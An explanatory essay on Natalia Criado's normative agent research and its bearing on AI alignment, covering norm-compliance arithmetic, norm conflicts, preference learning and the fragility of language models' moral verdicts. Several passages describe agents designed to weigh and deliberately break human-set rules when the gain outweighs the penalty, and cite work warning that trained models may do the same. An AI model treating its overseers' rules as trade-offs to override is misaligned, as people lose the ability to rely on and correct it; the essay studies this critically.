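# What Natalia Criado's normative agents research implies for AI alignment

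## The case for explicit norms: how Criado's agents decide whether to obey a rule

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act as people intend and within the rules people live by. Such a rule, or norm, requires or forbids anyone in a given role to do something under stated conditions. For example, a driver must stop at a red light, and a doctor must not disclose a patient's records. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs interact, were giving norms to software well before today's language models existed.

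Natalia Criado, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, designs software agents that store norms as explicit data and compute whether to follow them. Criado previously worked at King's College London, which runs the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI with Imperial College London. According to the centre's *People* page, Criado was a founding co-director.

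Criado's papers on these agents do not discuss alignment, so their implications for it have to be inferred from how the agents work. The abstract of Criado's talk about the doctoral centre, IIIA-CSIC's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to the subject. It presents explicit models, which engineers can verify and which can provide explanations people understand, as a route to safe AI. This describes the centre's programme and is not evidence of Criado's personal view.

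### From programmed rules to rules an agent can read

Criado's agents are BDI agents, programs that compute their decisions from explicit data structures called beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are statements about the agent's surroundings, desires are states of affairs with a positive or negative value for the agent, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing through a plan.

Early work on norms for such agents assumed closed systems, where every program cooperates towards one objective, and programmers wrote the rules into the code. In an open system, different people may design the agents for different purposes, so nobody can assume in advance how the agents will behave (Criado, 2011, *Reasoning About Norms Within Uncertain Environments*). Criado, Argente and colleagues (2014), in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, give two reasons why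 programmed rules fail in open systems: circumstances change and make the rules obsolete, and an agent may have to deal with others that follow different rules. An agent that stores its norms as data can add a norm, drop one, or tell another agent about it without a programmer's help.

A program that can read a norm can also weigh whether to follow it. Criado was not the first to have this idea. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews the field, describes earlier "deliberative normative agents" that can recognise a norm, adopt it, or deliberately break it. But Criado objected in 2011 that most existing proposals still treated norms as static constraints, built into the agent, whose validity nobody questioned. The thesis project aimed to treat violation as a reasoned choice that could have self-interested, emotional or cooperative motives, rather than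 as a random or rebellious act.

### A norm in seven parts

The result was n-BDI, an extension of the BDI agent with separate stores for norms and for norm instances. In the 2014 version a norm has seven parts. The authors' example is a rule for firemen:

| Part | What it holds | The fireman's norm |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Obligation or prohibition | Obligation |
| Condition | The action or state the norm controls | Abort the rescue |
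| Target | The role the norm addresses | Fireman |
| Activation | When the norm comes into force | The rescue is risky |
| Expiration | When it lapses | The fire is out |
| Sanction | The penalty for violation | None |
| Reward | The benefit of obedience | None |

Anything that no norm obliges or forbids is permitted. The norm covers any fireman and any rescue. A norm instance applies it to one agent in one situation, for example by requiring a particular fireman to abort the rescue in a particular building until the fire is out.

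Beliefs, desires and intentions in n-BDI each have a number between 0 and 1, because a robot with imperfect sensors seldom knows for certain that a situation is "risky". Criado and colleagues argue that earlier designs assumed that agents perceive the world with complete precision, which made those designs unsuitable for physical agents.

### The fireman's decision, step by step

The fireman is inside a burning building. It believes with strength 0.5 that the rescue is risky. It estimates a 0.5 chance of surviving if it aborts and, since the nearest victim is far off, a 0.25 chance of saving one more person if it continues. It assigns its own life and the victims' lives each the maximum value of 1, and it intends to continue.

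First the agent works out the norm's salience, meaning how important people take the norm to be on a scale from 0 to 1. Three experts send it their opinions: 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. (The authors suggest an instructor, the boss at the fire station and the leader of the brigade.) The agent weights each opinion by how close it lies to the other two, taking one minus the average distance, which gives weights of 0.7, 0.425 and 0.675. The weighted average is

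(0.75 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.425 + 0.8 × 0.675) / 1.8 = 0.64.

A plain average would be 0.58, so the dissenter has lost some influence. The method treats agreement as a sign of reliability, so a lone expert who happened to be right would also lose influence. Experts can also announce that a norm has been abolished by sending a salience of 0. The paper does not address how experts arrive at their figures or the larger question of where norms come from.

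The agent then calculates relevance by multiplying the salience by its certainty that the rescue is risky and its certainty that it is acting as a fireman, which gives 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32. It creates an instance of the norm with this relevance. As the fire dies down, the agent subtracts its growing certainty that the fire is out from this value, and it ignores the instance when the value reaches zero.

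The agent then decides whether to obey or violate the instance, which is called the compliance decision. It lists the consequences it expects from obeying and from violating, gives each a probability and a desirability (from −1 to 1), and takes the probability-weighted average of each list. Its willingness to obey is the average for obeying minus the average for violating. Aborting is certain if the fireman obeys, but the fireman neither wants nor dislikes it for its own sake, so its desirability is 0. The same is true of continuing if the fireman violates the instance.

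- Obey: (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.33
- Violate: (1 × 0 + 0.25 × 1) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.20

Willingness is therefore 0.13. The example sets the threshold for compliance at 0.05, so the fireman obeys. The agent creates a new desire to abort, with a strength of 0.32 × 0.13 = 0.04 (the paper misprints the second factor as 0.01). It then finds a plan that achieves this desire, gives up its intention to continue and leaves the building. The paper does not explain how a desire of strength 0.04 displaces an intention of strength 1. It leaves that step to the graded BDI architecture of Casali, Godo and Sierra, which n-BDI builds on.

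The same fireman would break the rule if a victim were somewhat nearer, because the chance of saving the victim, q, would be higher. With everything else fixed, the violating side averages q / (1 + q), and willingness falls to the threshold when q reaches about 0.40.

That test uses neither salience nor the certainty of danger. Both affect only the strength of the desire once the agent has decided to obey. Even if all three experts rated the norm at 0.99, a fireman with a 0.45 chance of a rescue would still carry on. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that the fireman needs salience to tell which norms it can violate if necessary.

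### What the simulation can show

Criado and colleagues tested the design in a simulated building, a square grid between 3 and 10 cells wide with a single exit. A new fire starts on a free cell at every step. The fireman searches for victims and carries them to the exit, and dies if fire blocks every path to it.

The simulation compared five firemen. One had no norm, and a second had the norm as a fixed constraint, so it left as soon as the share of neighbouring cells in flames passed a set level. The other three used n-BDI and differed only in their desires. The "empathetic" fireman valued its own life and the victims' lives at 1, the "coward" halved the value of the victims' lives, and the "brave" one halved the value of its own. The simulation ran 1,000 times for each combination of grid size, door size and number of victims. Success was victim survival multiplied by fireman survival.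 Victim survival was measured against the average number of people a fireman without norms rescued.

| Fireman | Victims saved | Fireman survives | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 99.96% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Fixed constraint | 81.0% | 79.2% | 63.1% |
| Empathetic n-BDI | 87.8% | 76.8% | 66.8% |
| Coward n-BDI | 84.2% | 79.8% | 66.2% |
| Brave n-BDI | 99.9% | 36.5% | 36.4% |

The experiment shows that the mechanism runs and that changing the desires shifts behaviour in the expected direction. The empathetic fireman's 3.6-point lead over the fixed constraint is thin evidence that weighing a norm works better than following it. The authors had tuned both designs to the success measure on the same range of grids, choosing a danger level of 0.31 for the constraint and a compliance threshold of 0.08 for n-BDI. They tuned the compliance threshold with the empathetic fireman's desires, then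 used the same value for the coward and brave firemen.

The two designs also use different information. The constrained fireman looks only at flames in adjacent cells, whereas the n-BDI fireman estimates its chances from its distance to the door and to the victims around it. A fixed rule with access to those distances might have performed as well. Criado and colleagues attribute the small margin to the use of only one fireman and expect it to grow with a team, but they did not test this. The simulation also includes only one norm, so it does not show how the agent copes when two norms conflict.

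### Readable reasons, conditional obedience

This design is useful for alignment because an auditor can find out why the fireman stayed in the building by looking up the norm, its salience, both lists of consequences and the value that decided the outcome. The auditor can also change any of these and run the calculation again. Preference learning, which trains a model on human judgements of which outputs are better, leaves no separate entry for each norm that someone could read or edit in this way. But the beliefs the agent takes as inputs can be false even when they are readable. If the 0.25 chance of saving a victim is wrong, the agent will break the rule for a bad reason that appears sound.

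The brave fireman has the same norm and beliefs as the empathetic fireman but differs in one desire. In the worked example, that difference lowers the value of obeying to 0.17, against 0.20 for violating, so its willingness to obey is −0.03 and it stays. In the simulation, its success was about 30 points lower than the empathetic fireman's and 27 points lower than that of the agent that followed a fixed rule. Discretion therefore helped a little when the agent's values suited the measure of success, but did much more harm when they did not. One can object that the measure is at fault, since the brave fireman saved nearly everyone it could. But somebody still had to decide how much a fireman's life counts, and storing the norm explicitly did not settle that.

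Sanctions can make the fireman more willing to obey, but a large enough gain can outweigh them. Suppose the norm carried a penalty that he dreads as much as possible (desirability −1) and, as the authors assume for simplicity, enforcement never fails. In the original example, his willingness to obey then rises from 0.13 to 0.67. But if staying brought three certain and fully desired outcomes instead of a 0.25 chance of one, the violating side would average (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.40, and he would accept the penalty and stay. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) raises this objection to current alignment training. If a model treats a norm only as a penalty to weigh against gains, a large enough gain can lead it to violate the norm even when it is sure to be caught. *Follow the Norm* (2026) similarly warns that norms a model learned in training may become variables in a strategic calculation once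 the model acts as an agent. In n-BDI the norm is such a variable by design, though people can read the calculation.

An agent can instead be designed to always obey, as in two architectures from the 2000s: noA, by Martin Kollingbaum, and the normative version of KGP (Knowledge-Goal-Plan) agents, by Sadri, Stathis and Toni. Both represent norms explicitly and put them ahead of the agent's own goals, even if those goals then fail. Criado and colleagues object that such designs assume following the norm is always best. They write that this may hold in a static environment, but that when circumstances change drastically, a norm can lose its validity and the agent needs a more elaborate way of reasoning about it.

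The reply is sound as far as it goes. It establishes that someone has to be able to set a norm aside, and it does not follow that the agent should do so by consulting its own desires. Later work offers other candidates:

- The people who write the norm can build in the exceptions. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a care robot that must call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless that person does not assent. Developers check the rules, then check the agent against them, and do not deploy it if either check fails. The price is that somebody must foresee the exception.
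- A human operator can decide. In the system of Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, a controller sets how strictly the agent abides by norms and can switch it to a riskier mode, for instance during an urgent rescue.
- Designers can divide the norms. *Norms at a Price* (2026) recommends an architecture that removes impermissible options altogether for a core of prohibitions, and leaves the vaguer cases to the agent's dispositions and to oversight.

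The last of these seems the most natural complement to n-BDI, whose arithmetic cannot represent a norm that no benefit can outweigh. A fireman can reasonably weigh his duty to leave a dangerous building against saving a life, but an agent that used the willingness formula for every norm would also weigh a ban on helping someone build a weapon, which would be unreasonable.

Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, come close to combining the two ideas in agents built on language models. Their agents also choose explicitly whether to comply with a rule, and one scenario is again a fire, but a violation must first pass a legitimacy test. The test covers whether compliance would cause real harm, whether the violation is minimal, and whether there is a lawful way to the same end. If the legitimacy score is below the agent's threshold, the agent is supposed to comply, however large the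 benefit of violating. With GPT-4o, a model now well behind the frontier, agents fleeing a fire broke the relevant traffic rules at 81% of decision points and unrelated rules at 2%. Agents without the added architecture broke the traffic rules only 12% of the time, and some of them queued at the red light during the fire. When the researchers removed the legitimacy test, the rate at which late commuters copied jaywalkers rose from 4% to 39%.

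In both n-BDI and PAVE, people wrote the rules by hand, and the agent's character helps to decide whether it obeys them. In n-BDI, character affects this decision through the agent's desires, and the threshold was the same for all three firemen. In PAVE, character affects it through the threshold, which a language model derives from a description of the persona and sets higher for cautious characters. n-BDI has one advantage, which is that its program applies the threshold by comparing two numbers, while PAVE's threshold is an instruction in a prompt and holds only if the model follows it.

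### Norm-aware BDI agents in 2026

Work on classical agents continues in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, by Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues (2026). They share Criado's premise that norms are useful partly because agents can break them, and give the example of people who left home during a complete COVID lockdown because they felt they had to see their family. They want agents to be able to add steps to a plan in order to comply, violate a norm knowingly, and switch to another plan because of the burden a norm would impose. None of the seven earlier approaches they compare has all three abilities. The comparison doesn't include Criado's n-BDI; the NBDI in their table is the work of other researchers.

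Their method turns each norm into a small tree of options, which programmers can add to an agent written in an existing BDI language without modifying the platform. For the norm that passengers must hold a ticket or pay a fine, the options are to ride without a ticket, to buy one, or to do nothing because the norm does not apply. The ticket costs 1 and the expected fine is 1.5. An agent that values public goods counts the ticket at half price and buys it, while one that resents such spending counts it at double and rides without paying. If driving becomes cheap enough, the agent takes the car. As in the brave fireman example, whether the agent obeys depends on a single number that represents what it cares about.

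Winikoff and colleagues list what remains to be done. Their agents cannot properly handle a prohibition on a state of affairs, such as being on a train without a ticket, because BDI platforms do not look ahead to see whether a plan will lead to it. The workaround is to forbid the action of boarding. Programmers also have to identify manually the points in a plan where a norm might apply. The researchers have yet to build a larger system, which would show whether the method works in complex scenarios and how much it slows the agent down. Their agents also cannot take on new norms while running. In theory, n-BDI agents can do this through messages from experts, but n-BDI requires its own architecture.

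## The case for learning norms from human data

An n-BDI agent can reason only about norms that somebody has already written in its formal language. According to Criado and colleagues, an agent could discover a norm by being told about it by other agents or by watching how they behave. n-BDI uses only the first method, so it depends on its experts, and Criado and colleagues leave aside how competent each expert is and how far to trust a message.

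The meaning of the norm is a harder problem. The fireman must abort when the rescue is "risky", and the worked example gives the agent a belief of strength 0.5 that it is. The paper acknowledges that the term is ambiguous and treats this as uncertainty. A number can represent doubt about whether the roof will fall, but it does not settle how much danger is too much. Somebody still has to decide which combinations of smoke, heat and distance warrant a strength of 0.5, and write a procedure to calculate it from sensor readings. A norm about "reasonable effort" or "undue distress" would need the same work again.

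### Applying a norm that nobody has defined

The strongest argument for machine learning is that it avoids most of this work. Language models learn how people use the word "risk" from vast amounts of human writing, including accident reports, safety manuals and arguments about whether someone was reckless. A user can therefore write "do not take too much risk", describe the building and get a sensible answer. The model can take a gas cylinder in the stairwell into account even if no programmer thought of gas cylinders, whereas a symbolic agent with no predicate for them would ignore it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, relies on this ability. Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because of the role of human text in its training.

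Written rules do worst in unforeseen cases. In *Alignment is social* (2025), Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, uses a standard example from AI safety to argue against narrow reward training. A robot learns to carry boxes across a room for a reward. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because nothing in its training concerned vases. A worker paid by the box would walk round the vase, having imagined how the employer and neighbours would react if it broke and what the legal consequences would be. A written rule would have the same gap as the robot's training unless its author had thought of vases, but a model that has learned how people treat each other's property has a fair chance of avoiding the vase.

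Rules in plain English can also be too narrow. Anthropic published its first constitution in 2023, and according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Claude struggled to apply those guidelines to new situations.

### How a model learns from comparisons

Human writing contains both reckless and careful advice, so a model trained on it may understand risk and still recommend taking too much. Preference learning is one way to push the model towards the answers people want. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the technique to problems that are hard to specify. People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to define what makes it better.

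Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human comparisons of its outputs and fit a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score, r. The fit assumes that the probability of a person preferring output a to output b is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

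Suppose a firefighter asks whether to go back for a victim on the far side of a burning building. Answer a is to leave, and answer b is to go back. Ten people compare the answers and eight prefer a. If the reward model starts with equal scores for both, it predicts a 50% preference for a. Training moves the scores apart until the prediction reaches 80%, which happens when the difference is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. Only the difference affects the prediction, so scores of 101.39 and 100 fit as well as 1.39 and 0. After training on many such pairs on many subjects, the reward model can also score answers that nobody has compared.

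In the third step, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. At the optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty. If the model began by giving the two answers equally often and β is 1, it ends up giving answer a 80% of the time. Lowering β to 0.25 raises that to 99.6%, which nearly eliminates the view held by two people in ten from the model's answers.

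The comparisons also record which answer won but not why. Some of the eight may have thought the rescue too dangerous, and others may have liked the tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, adds that annotators work under time pressure and within a culture, that reasonable annotators disagree, and that some reward confident answers even when they are wrong. A single score also cannot represent a group that prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, because it requires transitive preferences, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes.

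Preference training is not the source of everything a model knows about norms. Lambert describes it as one component of a longer process and says that it largely shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgements enter at every stage, from choosing the training data to auditing the finished system. They count context-sensitive judgement and contested values among the bottlenecks, and fitting a model more closely to human data does not remove these.

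### The same facts, a different verdict

Researchers have to infer a learned norm from behaviour, because it has no entry that an auditor can read. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, did this with 10,826 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information.

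The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-4 scored 0.85 with itself across repeated runs, but no two models scored above 0.33 with each other. Llama 2 blamed the narrator alone in 79% of cases and Claude Haiku in 8%. GPT-4 came closest to the forum's verdicts, at 0.34. One result gives the learning approach some support. The more models agreed that the narrator was or was not at fault, the more forum members tended to say the same. Many of these dilemmas have no clear answer, so some disagreement is expected. Still, developers who all train on human data can evidently produce models with very different norms.

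The follow-up is more troubling for anyone who wants to rely on a learned norm. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 newer posts and had a language model rewrite each in eleven ways without changing the conflict. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the conflict the same. Four models then judged the originals and the rewrites, giving about 129,000 verdicts on the rewrites alone. On a smaller sample, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the story.

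| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three repeated runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| An added cue about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| First-person retelling without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Third-person retelling | 27.3% |
| Same instructions, placed in the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

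Trivial edits changed no more of the models' verdicts than repeating the query did. The retellings had a larger effect, which Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute to point of view. But people on the forum already write in the first person, so the first-person retelling mainly removed the forum's conventions, and that alone changed about a fifth of the verdicts. The 55% figure is the least certain, because another model had to classify free-form advice as one of the five verdicts, and two human annotators doing the same job agreed only 66% of the time.

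In one post, the narrator tries to talk a girlfriend out of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four switched to blaming the narrator. Claude 3.7 now called the narrator "paternalistic". The new sentence reveals something about the narrator's attitude, so a shift is defensible, but the events in the post did not change. Someone who read only Claude's explanation of the edited post would find it convincing, which is a reason to be wary of treating a model's explanation as a record of the norm it applied.

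Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the sample that varied the instructions. All the models in both studies are far behind those of late 2026, so newer models may well give different percentages. The researchers also gave the rewritten stories only to models, so the results don't show how often people would have changed their minds.

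An n-BDI agent would pass this test easily, but only because it is given "risky, 0.5" and doesn't have to do the hard part, which is judging the risk from the firefighter's report. If a language model read the report and supplied the 0.5, the agent's beliefs, and therefore its decisions, would again be sensitive to wording.

### Norms that keep changing

Hadfield's argument challenges both learning norms from human data and writing them into a constitution. In Hadfield's account, a community's norms are the current outcome of people judging and punishing one another, so they are neither stored in individual heads nor fully stated in any document. The preferences that developers extract reflect only one moment, and a constitution is incomplete without institutions to settle what it means, as courts settle what "due process" requires. An audience member objected that each person carries a model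 of the shared norms, which training on human feedback could extract. Hadfield agreed that people carry such a model, but replied that an agent cannot store the result and stop watching, because norms can change quickly, as the norm on mask-wearing did during COVID.

On this view, AI needs "normative competence", the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it accepts. Hadfield's group has since tested for it. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a small language model as a newcomer with two other agents that were answering difficult exam questions. The two shared their reasoning only with agents that followed a hidden norm, and answered "No response." to anyone else. The norms were deliberately arbitrary, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", so that the newcomer could not know them from training.

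A newcomer with only a memory of the last ten debates mostly failed to pick up the norm, even with a much stronger model. Adding components that looked for a norm and edited the newcomer's answers helped considerably. But when the other agents also had personal quirks that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied those too. The researchers then capped answers at 200 words and chose quirks that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy less when copying takes more effort, but the models mostly kept copying, and the best model's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

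The experiment tests one narrow ability, which an agent that meets only familiar norms may seldom need. Nobody told the newcomer the rule, since that would have reduced the task to following instructions. In practice, telling the agent is often possible, as it is in n-BDI. Hadfield also proposes digital institutions through which AI agents could learn in real time how a community classifies an action, and these would serve much the same purpose as Criado's experts. But n-BDI has no way to learn norms by observation, and Hadfield regards what people punish as the most informative thing to observe.

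### Written principles inside a trained model

Developers already combine written norms with learning. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses its January 2026 constitution in training to generate synthetic examples and rank responses. Ranking responses against a document can replace some of the human comparisons in the procedure above. The new constitution favours principles over rigid rules but keeps a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants from its models in a comparable public document, the Model Spec.

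Anyone can read such a norm, as with Criado's. But an n-BDI program compares its stored norms with the agent's beliefs as part of its reasoning cycle, and Claude has no equivalent step. Instead, training has adjusted the model's weights so that answers in line with the constitution become more likely, and the document need not be present when the model answers. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long statement of its values that was not in its system prompt. A model that can recite a principle may still not act on it, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals.

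This matters most when something goes wrong or the norm changes. An n-BDI agent stops applying a norm if all the experts send a salience of 0, but deleting a sentence from Anthropic's constitution doesn't change the models Anthropic has already trained. When Claude breaks a principle, an auditor cannot look up whether it failed to see that the principle applied or saw this and gave it too little weight. n-BDI uses separate numbers for seeing that a norm applies and for weighing it. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes norms from training, which an agent may override under pressure, from rules held as data that constrain it while it runs. n-BDI sits between the two, since the agent's program has to consult the norm but the agent may then decide to violate it.

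### Learning the content, writing down the norm

Criado has also worked on the reverse combination, in which explicit norms get their content from data. *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), which she co-authored, aims to align the behaviour of devices such as smart speakers with their users' privacy preferences. Asking users directly works badly because many click through the questions without thinking.

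Their method is collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products. Suppose two users refuse to share data with a speaker's manufacturer, and one of them also refuses to share it with outside developers. The system predicts that the other would refuse too. More generally, it finds the people whose known answers are closest to the user's and averages their answers to the question the user hasn't answered, on a scale from −1 (total disapproval) to 1. If the average is low enough, the system creates a prohibition, and if it is high enough, a permission. Otherwise it creates no norm, and the device can ask the user.

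The researchers tested this on an existing survey of 1,737 people, who had each answered about 170 of 825 questions on a five-point scale. For 347 participants, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them from other participants' answers, usually those of the five most similar people.

| Method | Mean error, all test participants | Mean error, 100 most varied |
|---|---|---|
| Similar users | 0.60 | 0.75 |
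| Average of all participants | 1.04 | 1.29 |
| Random guess | 1.61 | 1.88 |

An average error of 0.6 points is a clear improvement on treating everyone alike. The system can also estimate when its predictions are less reliable, because its errors were smaller when the similar users agreed with one another. In a separate study, 47 people rated the norms it predicted for them above randomly generated ones. The improvement was statistically significant but modest, closing 24% of the gap between the random norms' ratings and a perfect score.

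For privacy, the direction of an error matters as much as its size, since a wrong permission exposes data while a wrong prohibition causes some inconvenience. The mean error doesn't distinguish between them. One of the proposed formulas for setting thresholds even favours permission. At full confidence, it permits sharing once the prediction reaches 0.33 but prohibits it only at −0.67. The device would therefore stop asking a user who seemed mildly in favour but keep asking one who seemed mildly against. Because the thresholds are explicit, a developer can see this bias and reverse it by changing a line of code.

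Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs many users and that they have not worked out how to handle a speaker shared by a family. The norms it produces are also simpler than those in n-BDI, with no sanctions, rewards or separate conditions for activation and expiry. Each norm records what one person would probably accept, so it does not meet Hadfield's demand for norms that a community shares and enforces.

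## When norms conflict or are broken

The fireman in Criado's simulation had only one norm to weigh, but an agent with several may face a norm conflict, in which it has to break at least one of them whatever it does. The people who rely on the agent also need a way to find out which norm it broke. Explicit norms make both problems easier to handle, but only while the agent's surroundings match the formal description its designers wrote.

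### Three norms and two servers

In *A Coherence Maximisation Process For Solving Normative Inconsistencies*, Criado, Black and Luck (2016) give two reasons why ranking norms in advance and obeying the highest fails to resolve conflicts. Designers fix the ranking before the agent runs, so it cannot reflect circumstances they did not foresee. A ranking also selects only one norm, so it does not tell the agent what to do with the others when several conflict at once. The second objection is weaker, since an agent could work down the list and keep every norm compatible with those above it.

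Their example is a program that stores web pages on a university's two servers, called "slow" and "fast". Three of its four norms are enough to show the method:

| Norm | Salience |
|---|---|
| A. Use the server that is not under maintenance | 1.0 |
| B. Do not use the fast server, which is for important pages | 0.6 |
| C. Do not use either server during a security threat | 0.8 |

Suppose the slow server is under maintenance and an attacker has broken in. Norm A now requires the fast server, while B and C forbid it. An agent with a fixed ranking obeys A because it has the highest salience, and keeps storing pages during the attack.

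Criado and colleagues instead adapt Paul Thagard's theory of coherence. The agent builds a network of its norms, its norm instances, and the beliefs and desires that bear on them. Positive links join items that support each other, and negative links join items that clash:

- A norm supports its own instance, and a more salient norm supports it more strongly.
- A belief that the norm has come into force supports the instance, and a belief that it has lapsed opposes it.
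- A desire supports an obligation that serves it and opposes a prohibition that stands in its way.
- Two instances support each other if obeying one entails obeying the other, and oppose each other if the agent cannot obey both.

Each instance also has an "ease of compliance" between 0 and 1, the agent's estimate of how easily it could obey. A norm supports its instance with strength (salience + ease − 1) / 3, or 0 if that is negative. The divisor is 2 for a norm that is always in force, such as B. In the example every ease is 1, so the strengths are 0.33 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.27 for C. The instances of B and C support each other and each opposes the instance of A, all with strength 1.

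The agent then tries every combination of instances and adds up the links that each combination satisfies. In the paper's worked figures, a positive link counts if the agent accepts both instances it connects, and a negative link counts if the agent accepts one and rejects the other.

| Norms obeyed | Coherence |
|---|---|
| A | 0.33 + 1 + 1 = 2.33 |
| B | 0.30 + 1 = 1.30 |
| C | 0.27 + 1 = 1.27 |
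| A and B | 0.63 + 1 = 1.63 |
| A and C | 0.60 + 1 = 1.60 |
| B and C | 0.57 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.57 |
| All three | 0.90 + 1 = 1.90 |

The agent obeys B and C and stores nothing, which is also the outcome Criado and colleagues obtain with all four norms.

The agent's answer is sensible, but it oddly depends on B, a housekeeping rule. If the university had never adopted B, A would score 1.33 and C 1.27, and the program would keep using the fast server during the attack. Certain beliefs about the maintenance and the attack would not change this, because they add the same 0.33 to each side. The method raises a norm's score when other norms agree with it, so anyone who can add a redundant norm can change which norm wins.

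The choice of formula also affects the agent's decision. For agents that cannot comply with many norms at once, the paper gives a version that divides the total by the number of accepted items. With items counted as in the paper's figures, A scores 2.33 / 2 = 1.17 and the pair B and C scores 3.57 / 4 = 0.89, so the agent chooses the fast server again.

### How well the method chooses

Criado and colleagues tested the method on two of the norms, the ban on the fast server and a permission for academics to use it when the slow one is overloaded. They ran each experiment 1,000 times with random saliences and other values. They compared coherence with a fixed ranking by salience and with a conditional ranking, which averages salience, ease and any relevant beliefs or desires.

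| The chosen norm was one that... | Coherence | Fixed ranking | Conditional ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent could not obey | 22.8% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| did not apply to the agent's user | 14.3% | 33.3% | 23.8% |
| had expired | 8.8% | 51.9% | 21.0% |
| the user did not want | 1.6% | 49.0% | 6.0% |

Part of the advantage comes from the scoring, which does not count an unresolved conflict as an error. In the first experiment, coherence left about a quarter of the conflicts unresolved. In the runs where it did decide, it chose a norm the agent could not obey about 30% of the time, only slightly better than always picking the easier norm (33%).

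The last row counts it as an error when the agent upholds the ban even though the user wanted the fast server. That is reasonable for a program that looks after someone's web pages. An alignment researcher might not want this measure, though, because an agent whose users sometimes want harmful things should not score better for dropping a rule that blocks them.

In a second test, with 2 to 20 randomly generated norms, the method removed nearly all the conflicts. This shows that it finds norms the agent can obey together, but not that they are the right norms. The method can also leave a conflict unresolved, which may be more useful. Criado and colleagues suggest that the agent could then wait, delegate the task or propose a change to the norms, and that repeated unresolved conflicts may be a sign that the norms are faulty.

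### When people disagree about what is right

Coherence is a way to weigh norms that a community has already adopted. A deeper conflict arises when people disagree about what makes an action right, and Criado's work on this addresses alignment directly. dblp's publication list, *Natalia Criado*, includes a 2020 paper with Jazon Szabo and Jose Such on the role of values and norms in practical reasoning. A 2022 paper responds to the "value alignment problem" by arguing that machines need to combine qualitative and quantitative reasoning about values, according to the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence's *Paper by Jazon Szabo on ‘Integrating Quantitative and Qualitative Reasoning for Value Alignment’* (2022).

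The group's next paper, *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023), examines a danger in combining moral views. Its example is a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, a person has collapsed near the flames. The door to the left-hand room is closed, and there is a 50% chance that the four people who live there are inside. A utilitarian theory favours the left room, where the expected number of people saved is two. A theory based on duties favours the right room, because the robot can see someone there in immediate danger.

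| | Utilitarian theory | Duty-based theory |
|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 |

The robot gives the utilitarian theory a credence (degree of acceptance) of 0.99, because nearly all the people it serves support it, and gives the other theory 0.01. The standard proposal, maximising expected choiceworthiness, multiplies each theory's score by its credence and adds the results:

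- Left: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- Right: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

The robot goes right, against the view that has 99% of its credence. It would do the same for any credence in the duty-based theory above 1 in 9,001. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory that few people hold decides the outcome because it uses enormous numbers. Szabo and colleagues prove that the standard method is vulnerable to this however small the credence is. They do not think rescaling the scores solves the problem, because some prohibitions, such as the one on torture in international law, are meant to hold whatever the consequences.

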